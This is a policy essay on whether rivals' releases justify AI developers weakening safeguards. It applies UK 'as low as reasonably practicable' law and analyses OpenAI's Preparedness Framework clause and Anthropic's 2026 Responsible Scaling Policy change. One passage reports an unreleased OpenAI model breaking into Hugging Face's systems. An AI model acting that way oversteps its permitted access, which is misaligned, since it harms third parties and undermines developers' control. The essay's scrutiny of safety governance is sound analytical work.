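# Whether competitive pressure and competitors' releases excuse forgoing AI safeguards

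## Three arguments from competition and the legal test they meet

Companies that build advanced AI models compete for customers, researchers and investment, and safeguards cost them money and sometimes slow them down. Some developers have therefore argued that a company need not adopt a safeguard, or may weaken one it already has, while its rivals go without it. Employers and energy companies made versions of this argument to regulators and courts before AI developers did, and British safety law has a well-developed test for when a company may leave out a precaution that would reduce risk.

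Suppose a developer finds that its model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. The developer can add a classifier, a second program that filters out dangerous requests and answers. A rival sells a model of similar ability without one. Is that a good reason for the developer to leave the classifier out?

Something close to this has happened with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested the model. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 trailed the leading American models of the time by a matter of months in cyber and biology abilities, yet it refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. Z.ai can put safeguards on the version it hosts, but anyone who runs the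 model on their own hardware can remove them.

### Three reasons for leaving the filter out

The cost argument is that the developer cannot afford the filter because its rivals do not bear the same expense. That expense includes more than the classifier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also lists a scheme for exempting trusted users, paid hunts for weaknesses, threat intelligence and security controls. The developer may also lose subscribers, such as a biologist whose harmless question the filter blocks. This loss is partly avoidable. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduces a benchmark of how models respond to biological requests, reports that a model can become safer without refusing too much. But the commercial sacrifice can be real. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*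 (2026) that the company has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

According to the small-effect argument, the developer could pay for the filter, but it would add very little safety because a person it stops can use the rival's model instead. SecureBio supplies the factual premise that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are available. The conclusion that the developer can leave the filter out also requires the premise that a developer is responsible only for the difference its filter makes to the combined risk from everyone's models.

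The falling-behind argument is the stronger claim that the precaution itself is dangerous. Anthropic gives it as a reason for no longer promising certain safeguards regardless of what others do. It argues that if one developer paused to put protections in place while others pressed on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a collective action problem and as the company's main justification for the change. Anthropic adds that the situation has not yet arisen. It also does not use the argument against the filter, which it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do. This distinction seems right, because a company could lose its lead by pausing for several months, and it is much harder to see how a filter would have that effect.

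A developer who relies on both the small-effect and the falling-behind arguments has to reconcile them. The small-effect argument treats the company's conduct as nearly irrelevant to total risk, since others will fill any gap it leaves, while the falling-behind argument treats the company's place in the race as important to everybody's safety. Both can hold if a rival can supply an answer about pathogens that the company withholds but cannot replace a safety-minded leader. The developer has to argue for both of those claims, with separate evidence for each.

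### How UK law weighs a precaution

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers in Great Britain to protect their workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". Risk specialists usually use the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) to describe the level to which risk must be reduced, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace regulator, treats the two phrases as the same test. The person or company that owes the duty is called the duty holder.

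The test goes back to the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. The duty holder weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble. It may omit the precaution only if it can show that the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. ALARP therefore requires the duty holder to adopt a measure that costs slightly more than it saves, even though an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme cases. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion capable of killing 150 people would obviously be proportionate.

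Most decisions don't involve that kind of calculation. Inspectors usually compare a company's controls with "relevant good practice", the standards that HSE recognises as satisfying the law in similar circumstances. A new technology may have no such standard. HSE then expects the company to follow whatever good practice exists, ask what more it could do, and do it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

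How strongly the scales tilt depends on how large the risk was to begin with. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) sorts risks into three bands:

| Band | Guideline for an individual's yearly risk of death | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Intolerable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public | The activity must change or stop, whatever its benefits, save in exceptional cases |
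| Tolerable if ALARP | Between those limits and 1 in a million | The activity may go on if the duty holder keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | The regulator does not usually press for more |

HSE's separate guideline for disasters regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. A biological attack could kill that many people, but the threshold cannot simply be applied to such attacks, because HSE derived it from a cluster of industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames and regards it as directly applicable only to major industrial installations.

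The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states in its current guidance, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, that the legal duty applies in every band of the table, not just the middle one. The bands mainly determine how much attention the regulator gives a risk. A company can therefore be in breach for skipping a cheap improvement even if its risk is broadly acceptable. It can also do everything reasonably practicable and still be left with an unacceptable risk.

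When a duty holder expresses both cost and benefit in money, "gross" becomes a number called the disproportion factor, the ratio of cost to benefit above which it may decline the measure. No court has fixed this number. The figures in circulation come from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, where John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for low risks to the public and around 10 for higher ones. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals and since withdrawn, mentions 10 as a suggested maximum and acknowledges that nobody has settled how the factor should rise with risk. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also withdrawn, instead treats 10 as the minimum at the edge of the intolerable band. Beyond that edge, cost is nearly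 irrelevant. The factors are best read as rules of thumb, and HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as a duty holder's entire case. HSE is reviewing its guidelines for inspectors but does not intend to change the principles behind the three bands, so the withdrawals do not seem to signal a change of doctrine.

### Where each argument enters the weighing

Write C for the yearly sacrifice, B for the money value of the risk that the precaution removes, and D for the disproportion factor. The duty holder may omit the precaution only if

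C > D × B.

The cost argument raises C, the small-effect argument shrinks B, and the falling-behind argument subtracts from B whatever new risk the precaution creates.

An invented example shows how the three arguments differ. Suppose the filter costs £20 million a year and removes risk worth £10 million a year, or about six expected deaths at HSE's 2008 value of £1.65 million per death prevented. If the original risk was high enough for a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must install the filter, because it costs only twice the value of the risk it removes.

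ONR allows profit lost because of a safety measure to count as sacrifice, but not a company's inability to pay. If the unfiltered rival draws away customers worth £40 million a year in profit, C therefore rises to £60 million and the ratio to 6, still below the factor of 10. The cost argument would succeed against a factor of 2 or 3, so whether it succeeds depends heavily on how grave the risk was at the start.

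The small-effect argument has a larger effect on the result. If nine-tenths of the risk that the filter would have removed comes back through the rival's model, B falls to £1 million. Even at the original cost of £20 million, the ratio is now 20, and the developer may leave the filter out. The result therefore depends on whether B should include the effect of the rival's model. In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE usually starts from the present situation in the duty holder's own undertaking. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that many AI developers instead rely on marginal risk, the difference from a chosen baseline, and that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the risk that other available models already pose, it rises with every release, so each company can truthfully report a small addition while the total risk keeps growing.

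The factor makes no difference to the falling-behind argument. Suppose that fitting the filter delays the developer and lets a careless rival take the lead, which adds risk worth £12 million a year. The filter's net benefit is then minus £2 million, and a bias in favour of safety can't justify a precaution that makes people less safe. An argument this powerful needs good evidence for the £12 million, which is a guess about how rivals, customers and governments would react.

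Safety regulators are familiar with the general form of the argument. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives the example of a chemical site that switches from bulk storage to drums. The change makes the neighbours safer but exposes the workers who change the drums to a new hazard. The operator must weigh that hazard against the benefit, but only to the extent that it controls the added risk. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point, because a chemical company controls how its own staff handle drums, while an AI developer does not control what its competitors release.

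The inequality does not include whether a rival has a filter. A rival's lack of one can matter indirectly, as evidence of what the industry regards as normal, but ONR ranks unwritten industry custom last among the sources of good practice, below codes, official guidance and published standards. HSE also calls it a fallacy to suppose that a high standard becomes the legal minimum because a few employers have adopted it, so other developers are not obliged to install a filter just because one careful developer has.

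### What the test can do for AI

No law now imposes an ALARP duty specifically on AI developers. The 1974 Act binds them as it binds other employers in Great Britain, but regulators have not turned it into a standard for releasing models. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that without an agreed standard, developers must determine for themselves how much assurance is enough. Anthropic calls its own policy a "voluntary framework", and in November 2026 Amodei was still proposing risk assessment requirements as one element of future legislation. The UK material is useful for its reasoning, because people with real plants and budgets have been making similar excuses under this test since 1949, and regulators have had to work out which considerations should count.

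Some researchers want to apply the test directly to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends ALARP for frontier AI partly because ordinary risk scoring, which multiplies probability by severity, breaks down when the possible harm is human extinction and the severity looks infinite. ALARP has the same problem when used as a formula. If severity is infinite, so is the benefit of any precaution that lowers the probability at all, and no sacrifice could ever be grossly disproportionate. ALARP still helps as a qualitative discipline, because it requires the developer to list what more it could do and give a reason for each thing it has not done.

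### Explaining, excusing and mitigating

A developer can cite competition in three ways to account for its conduct, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from shifting between them. First, competition may explain why the developer omitted a safeguard. For example, managers may have shipped a model without a filter because a rival's launch was a week away. Amodei offers this kind of explanation when he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". Such an explanation can be true and still leave open whether the managers did wrong.

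If an excuse succeeds, the developer broke no duty. Reasonable practicability works this way in UK law, where HSE describes the phrase as giving duty holders a defence. To serve as such a defence, the three arguments have to meet the gross disproportion test.

Mitigation is considered after a breach has been found, and competition then affects only how severely the authorities respond. HSE matches its enforcement to the risk and to the seriousness of the breach. ONR also decides whether a company has complied before deciding how to respond. In choosing its response, it may consider the company's record, its cooperation, and even risks at somebody else's site, which the company could not have counted in its own assessment. An AI regulator that worked the same way could find a developer in breach for omitting the filter and still treat it more leniently because an unfiltered rival had made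 the omission less harmful. However, ONR does not weigh national considerations such as defence or electricity supply, because it believes it has no lawful authority to do so. Under that model, a developer arguing that its country must not lose the AI race would have to make that argument to the government.

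## OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI has written a form of the small-effect argument into its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It is a frontier safety framework, which is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two capability levels for each. A model at the High level would significantly increase the danger from existing ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI commits not to release one until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at the Critical level would create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place during its development. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

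The April 2025 version added a way to relax these requirements. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards in that area. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the change, lists four conditions. OpenAI would rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

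OpenAI's stated reason is that such a release could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. It also says it wants to reinforce responsible practice across the industry. There is a reasonable case for writing such a clause down, because a company under pressure might relax its safeguards anyway, and published conditions give outsiders something to hold it to. How useful those conditions are depends on whether outsiders can tell if OpenAI has met them.

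### Who applies the conditions

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI brings in outside evaluators only when it thinks a release warrants them. The company therefore judges whether it may relax a safeguard, even though it would save money by doing so. A British duty holder also makes the first judgment, but an inspector or a court can then overrule it.

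There is also some doubt about who does the underlying work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### What would satisfy them

OpenAI can fairly easily confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model if the rival publishes the weights, because it can download them and run the tests it runs on its own models. This is harder with a closed model, because outsiders can count its refusals but can't see how closely the rival watches for misuse or how quickly it bans accounts. OpenAI lists both among the safeguards it might rely on itself. A model that rarely refuses could therefore look unprotected even if the rival monitors it well.

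Even a well-documented release may not show that the risk landscape has changed, and OpenAI's two texts differ on this point. The framework requires OpenAI to confirm only that the scenario has occurred, and the scenario includes a rival developing a dangerous model without releasing it. The announcement refers to a release and to an actual change in the landscape. This stricter version seems better, because attackers cannot switch to a model that nobody outside the rival company can use.

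Another problem is that each capability level covers a wide range. A rival's model that barely reaches High could justify weaker safeguards on an OpenAI model that is far more capable but falls just short of Critical. If OpenAI kept its safeguards, attackers would be left with the weaker model, so the safeguards would still prevent much of the harm they were meant to prevent.

Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition to check. But OpenAI sets no deadline for it, so the notice could come after the release. OpenAI also doesn't commit to naming the rival or describing the safeguard it has weakened, and critics have asked for more such detail. If OpenAI had to name the rival and explain what was dangerous about the rival's conduct, the notice would put some pressure on that company, and independent researchers could test the claim.

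The small-effect argument relies on the condition about overall risk. OpenAI doesn't define "overall risk", which could mean own risk, from OpenAI's models and conduct, or total risk, from all developers' models together. If it meant own risk, OpenAI could hardly ever use the clause, because weakening an effective safeguard nearly always raises that risk. The surrounding text also supports the total-risk reading, since OpenAI refers there to the risk of severe harm "in the world". Elsewhere, OpenAI describes a focus on marginal risk that takes other systems on the market into account.

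To meet this condition, OpenAI would need to estimate how many of the people its safeguard stops would turn to the rival's model, and how far they would get with it. It would also need to decide what counts as a meaningful increase. If an adjustment raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 5,000 people by even a tenth of a percentage point, it would add five expected deaths a year. At HSE's 2008 value for preventing a death, avoiding them would be worth more than £8 million a year, before applying any disproportion factor.

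The last condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, so the minimum it sets depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival had none, one weak filter would be enough. OpenAI includes the condition to avoid a race to the bottom, and this might work if all safeguards could be ranked on one scale. Suppose two companies adopt the same clause and the first is more protective. The first could lower its safeguards almost to the second's level, but the decline would stop there because the second, already less protective, couldn't lower its own.

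In practice there is no such scale. OpenAI's list of safeguards against malicious users includes refusals that are hard to get around, monitoring, and checks on who gets access. A company with better refusals and a company with better monitoring could each sincerely believe it was more protective, and cite the other as a reason to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI promises to share information that validates its claim, but doesn't specify with whom. An independent assessor could compare the two companies, but only if the rival cooperated.

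### Rivals' releases in the ordinary review

OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI has it consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how those companies protect them. The four conditions don't apply to this judgment, so the group could conclude that fewer safeguards are sufficient because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment.

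Perhaps OpenAI intends a narrower use than that. It has committed to publishing its reasoning for major deployments, subject to redactions, so an attentive reader might notice if a rival's model had been decisive. Still, competitors' conduct seems more likely to affect a release through this clause, because it is part of the routine process and using it wouldn't embarrass the company.

### How small adjustments add up

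A series of small adjustments can add a lot of risk. As an invented example, suppose that total risk starts at 100 units a year, of which OpenAI's models contribute 10, and that OpenAI regards any increase of up to 10% in the total as not meaningful. Rivals then release three unprotected models, each of which adds 20 units, and OpenAI responds to each release by relaxing a safeguard.

| Round | Total after the rival's release | Risk OpenAI's adjustment adds | Increase over that total | New total | OpenAI's own risk |
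|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 10 | 8.3% | 130 | 20 |
| 2 | 150 | 13 | 8.7% | 163 | 33 |
| 3 | 183 | 16 | 8.7% | 199 | 49 |

Each adjustment passes the test, but together they add 39 units of risk, more than a third of the original total, and almost quintuple OpenAI's own risk. The allowance also grows as total risk rises, because 10% of the total is 12 units in the first round and about 18 in the third. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival would not necessarily prevent this, since the rivals in the example have no safeguards.

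OpenAI could prevent the accumulation by comparing the sum of its adjustments with a fixed starting point. With a limit of 10% of the original 100 units, it would use up its whole allowance in the first round. The clause on safeguards has no fixed starting point, but OpenAI already uses one when it measures biological capability. It defines the High level by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's later model doesn't make OpenAI's own look less dangerous.

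### The critics and the record so far

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected early reactions. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions. Neither discussed the clause's conditions in the remarks quoted. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected to a different change. He accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall to see the update.

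Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause is narrower, because the rival must also lack comparable safeguards and OpenAI must keep some of its own. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* offered a more measured criticism, judging the new version better than the old one but too underspecified to be much of a commitment. In particular, OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to a model with Critical capabilities.

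OpenAI had to work that out in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then found that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks for models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. *Safety overview* (2026), published when GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, reports significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions.

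This counts against the broadest version of Marcus's charge, since OpenAI accepted delay and expense in a competitive market. It is weaker evidence about the clause, because OpenAI was responding to a serious incident and to its own model's abilities, and may not have had a less careful rival at the same level to point to.

The April 2025 version still seems to be in force in late 2026. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way, but on September 1 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version when it designated Astra as Critical. In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

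OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. It would have to publicly acknowledge an adjustment, and there is no sign that it has done so. Its announcements about Astra also describe safeguards getting stronger. Rivals' releases could still have had some influence through the ordinary review, which doesn't require a public acknowledgement.

### Comparable wording at other developers

Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. This wording is looser than OpenAI's clause, which requires a rival to have built something dangerous. DeepMind could forgo its protocols just because others in the field had not taken similar precautions, and it did not commit to announcing such a change. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced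 a third version of the framework, which covers more kinds of risk.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the most serious risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified. Read literally, this means a model would fall below that level if another available model already enabled the same attack. The strictest requirements would then never have applied, so Meta would have no safeguard to relax. OpenAI acknowledges drawing on Meta's framework for its own criteria, but it asks whether someone could cause the harm with existing tools and without frontier AI, which excludes rivals' models from the comparison.

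Anthropic's 2026 policy change relies more on the falling-behind argument.

### When the law enforces a developer's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A developer that includes a clause like OpenAI's in its framework can lower a safeguard without breaching the framework, provided that it meets the clause's conditions. Those conditions also become legally binding, so a developer that relaxed a safeguard and never acknowledged it would be breaking the law.

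OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, contains no provision on rivals' releases. OpenAI declares this document under SB 53 and also uses it as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. The risks it covers are those stemming from OpenAI's own models, and they include comparatively small disasters, such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

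An adjustment could therefore satisfy the Preparedness Framework and still conflict with the Governance Framework. For example, the total risk of a catastrophe that kills thousands might barely change while the risk that OpenAI's own model contributes to 50 deaths rises substantially. It is uncertain how tightly the Governance Framework constrains OpenAI, because the company makes a holistic judgment about what is acceptable and can amend the document. OpenAI has committed to publishing material changes and its justification within 30 days of making them, so the public might learn of a lower standard a month after it took effect. That is still better than the clause on rivals' releases, which has no such deadline.

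SB 53 also limits the small-effect argument. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, but the source must be something other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of model that these companies build. A developer can therefore use this exception if its model's answer is also in a textbook, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

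The EU Code uses comparison with other models differently, to let a provider do less new assessment work on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI relies on this to skip some updates to its model reports. The reference model is meant to be one already regarded as safe, so a rival's model without safeguards does not seem to qualify.

Both regimes leave the developer to write much of its own standard, which may give it a reason to keep its stricter promises in a separate document. OpenAI says its Governance Framework meets baseline legal requirements and uses its Preparedness Framework for practices that can go further. The Preparedness Framework contains both the clause on rivals and the stricter safeguards that the clause would let OpenAI relax. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, OpenAI asks governments for harmonised rules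 and for intervention that changes developers' incentives. Rules that also bound its rivals would remove many of the occasions for using the clause, though they would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

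## Anthropic's 2026 policy change

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy's central if-then commitments required Anthropic to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, and to pause training or hold the model back if those safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause and gave competition as its main reason.

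### Exceptions in the earlier versions

The promise had an exception for rivals' conduct from the start. Under the 2023 wording, which GovAI quotes, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a developer scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, where AI could help stop it.

In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the rival's actions also had to pose a serious risk to the world, and Anthropic justified the exception on the grounds that its own models would then add little risk. If it lowered its safeguards, Anthropic would acknowledge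 the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

This is the small-effect argument, and it resembles the clause OpenAI adopted six months later. Anthropic put the exception in a footnote, so the promise looked firmer than it was. At the top of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

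### What version 3.0 changed

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The plans include the ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse, which have been in place since May 2025. The recommendations include security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic had previously presented some of these recommendations as its own commitments, but it now says it can't commit to following them unilaterally.

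According to GovAI, Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. The old policy started from a high level of protection, which Anthropic could reduce if competitors didn't match it. Anthropic now starts from a lower level and adds protection if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead.

This matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time. Under the 2024 clause, Anthropic needed some reason to believe a rival lacked safeguards before it could relax its own. Now it has to do more only if it has evidence about its rivals. Under the gross disproportion test, the uncertainty would count against the company.

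### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's central reason is the falling-behind argument. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, put it more bluntly to TIME. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. He also said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that the company was making a U-turn.

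Kaplan's fuller explanation, which Mowshowitz reproduces, mixes two arguments. Kaplan worried that Anthropic would "lose relevance as an innovator who understands the frontier", which is an argument about falling behind. But in the scenario Kaplan described, Anthropic was also "not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem", which is the strongest form of the small-effect argument. That claim is awkward for a company at or near the front of the field, because if Anthropic has the most capable model, nobody else's model can yet do the same damage.

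In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave a longer, three-part explanation. First, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. Even an extensive laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest requirements. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

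The third part, a claim about feasibility, seems right as far as it goes. No sensible safety rule requires a company to install a safeguard that doesn't exist. But the old policy offered an alternative, which was to stop until the safeguard did exist, and British regulators take a similar position when the remaining risk is intolerable. Anthropic's case for not stopping therefore depends mostly on its claim that the world would be less safe if it stopped alone.

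The 2024 exception already covered much of the situation that Anthropic fears, which weakens the case for the change. If Anthropic had reached a threshold first, without adequate safeguards, and paused, it could have invoked the exception and resumed once a rival without such safeguards was about to reach the same threshold. Anthropic might have lost its lead under the old policy, along with some customers and staff, but the policy didn't require it to stay paused while competitors without adequate safeguards overtook it.

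There are better reasons for not relying on the exception. Anthropic may not learn in time that a rival is close, and a company can't restart a large training programme quickly. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Using the exception would also have given it a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. These are reasonable grounds for a rewrite, though they concern incentives and poor information more than careless developers winning a race.

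*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still includes, unchanged, Anthropic's admission that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Anthropic had given up the promise based on a forecast. Preparing early has an advantage, because a company that rewrites its rules during a crisis is harder to believe. But a forecast needs evidence, and Anthropic has published more about what it would lose by leaving the frontier than about how much danger its absence would create.

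Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest account of those losses. Anthropic argues that it can make safety practices easy enough for other companies to copy only by trying them out while it competes. It also believes that policymakers take its warnings more seriously because it builds leading models. Its examples include published methods for resisting jailbreaks, tools for testing alignment, and its support for California's SB 53. Anthropic adds that it doesn't regard its position as something to preserve "at all costs". These points make it plausible that the world would lose something if Anthropic fell behind, but they provide no way to compare that loss with the risk of training a model whose safeguards aren't ready.

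### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic did break a promise, and that people had relied on it when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. On this view, the 2024 exception was for emergencies, whereas under version 3.0 Anthropic is willing to cross a dangerous threshold before anyone else does. Mowshowitz expects the conduct of "the other guys" to become an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk, and thinks Anthropic's endorsement of this reasoning will make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Mowshowitz still thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word.

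Anthropic's staff defended the change in different ways. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He granted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was giving up its ability to change course.

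That impression came partly from Anthropic's own employees. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic of the first version that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Hubinger later maintained that he had been describing where the lines were, not guaranteeing that Anthropic would never move them. Another employee, Drake Thomas, thought the new policy was a substantial improvement, but said that staff, including Thomas, had shown poor judgement in presenting the old commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be. A third, Sam Bowman, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be by 2026.

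GovAI's view of the change was rather negative at first but became more favourable. It had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so it thought less was lost than other critics did, and it preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. It still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. It also argued that if, as Anthropic reasoned, this is a collective action problem that only regulation can solve, the company should have been pushing harder for regulation.

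Both assessments can be largely right. Anthropic may have been too confident in making the promise and wise to abandon it. The loss of trust also affects the falling-behind argument, which depends on Anthropic being much more careful than whoever would replace it at the front. A company's record of keeping difficult commitments is some of the best evidence of how careful it is, and this episode makes Anthropic's record worse. Anthropic can point to other evidence, including the filters it kept and the unflattering details it now publishes about its models.

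### Conditions for citing other developers' risk

Version 3.0 limits when Anthropic can cite its competitors. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, in which it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. The reports distinguish marginal risk from absolute risk, which Anthropic defines in the February report as the risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own.

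This measure is unusual, and it is useful because a developer can't improve its score by pointing to bad competitors, and the score doesn't fall each time one of them releases something. Suppose that four companies sell models that would help someone make a pathogen, and a fifth releases another with equally weak safeguards. The fifth adds little risk, so its marginal risk is small, but its absolute risk is high because the world would be dangerous if all five behaved that way. If the fifth had excellent safeguards, its absolute risk would be low even if the other four were careless.

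In version 3.4, Anthropic commits to acknowledging when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is limited. If it concludes that the absolute risk from systems like its own is high, and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its models' abilities and safeguards with those of relevant competitors and explain how the comparison affected its assessment. In that case, it must also describe any benefits of keeping its existing models available or building better ones, and report what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

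If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the directors. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can't approve it by themselves.

The requirement to report on advocacy is good, because a company that blames its conduct on a lack of regulation should be trying to get some. The need for approval also makes it harder for managers to adopt the argument quietly. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock market filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. The policy also has no ceiling on absolute risk equivalent to HSE's intolerable band, so Anthropic could meet all these conditions and continue however high the risk.

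### What the Risk Reports have relied on

Anthropic does not seem to have needed the marginal-risk procedure in either of the two Risk Reports so far. In February, it rated all four dangers it tracks as low or very low and said that its work therefore passed a cost-benefit test. It added that its discussion of benefits might become "more load-bearing" if the risks rose.

The second report came out in August. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that two of the four ratings had worsened, one after Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. Neither went above "low". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomes Anthropic's decision to assess both absolute and marginal risk. Because none of the four ratings was above "low", Anthropic had no high absolute risk to excuse.

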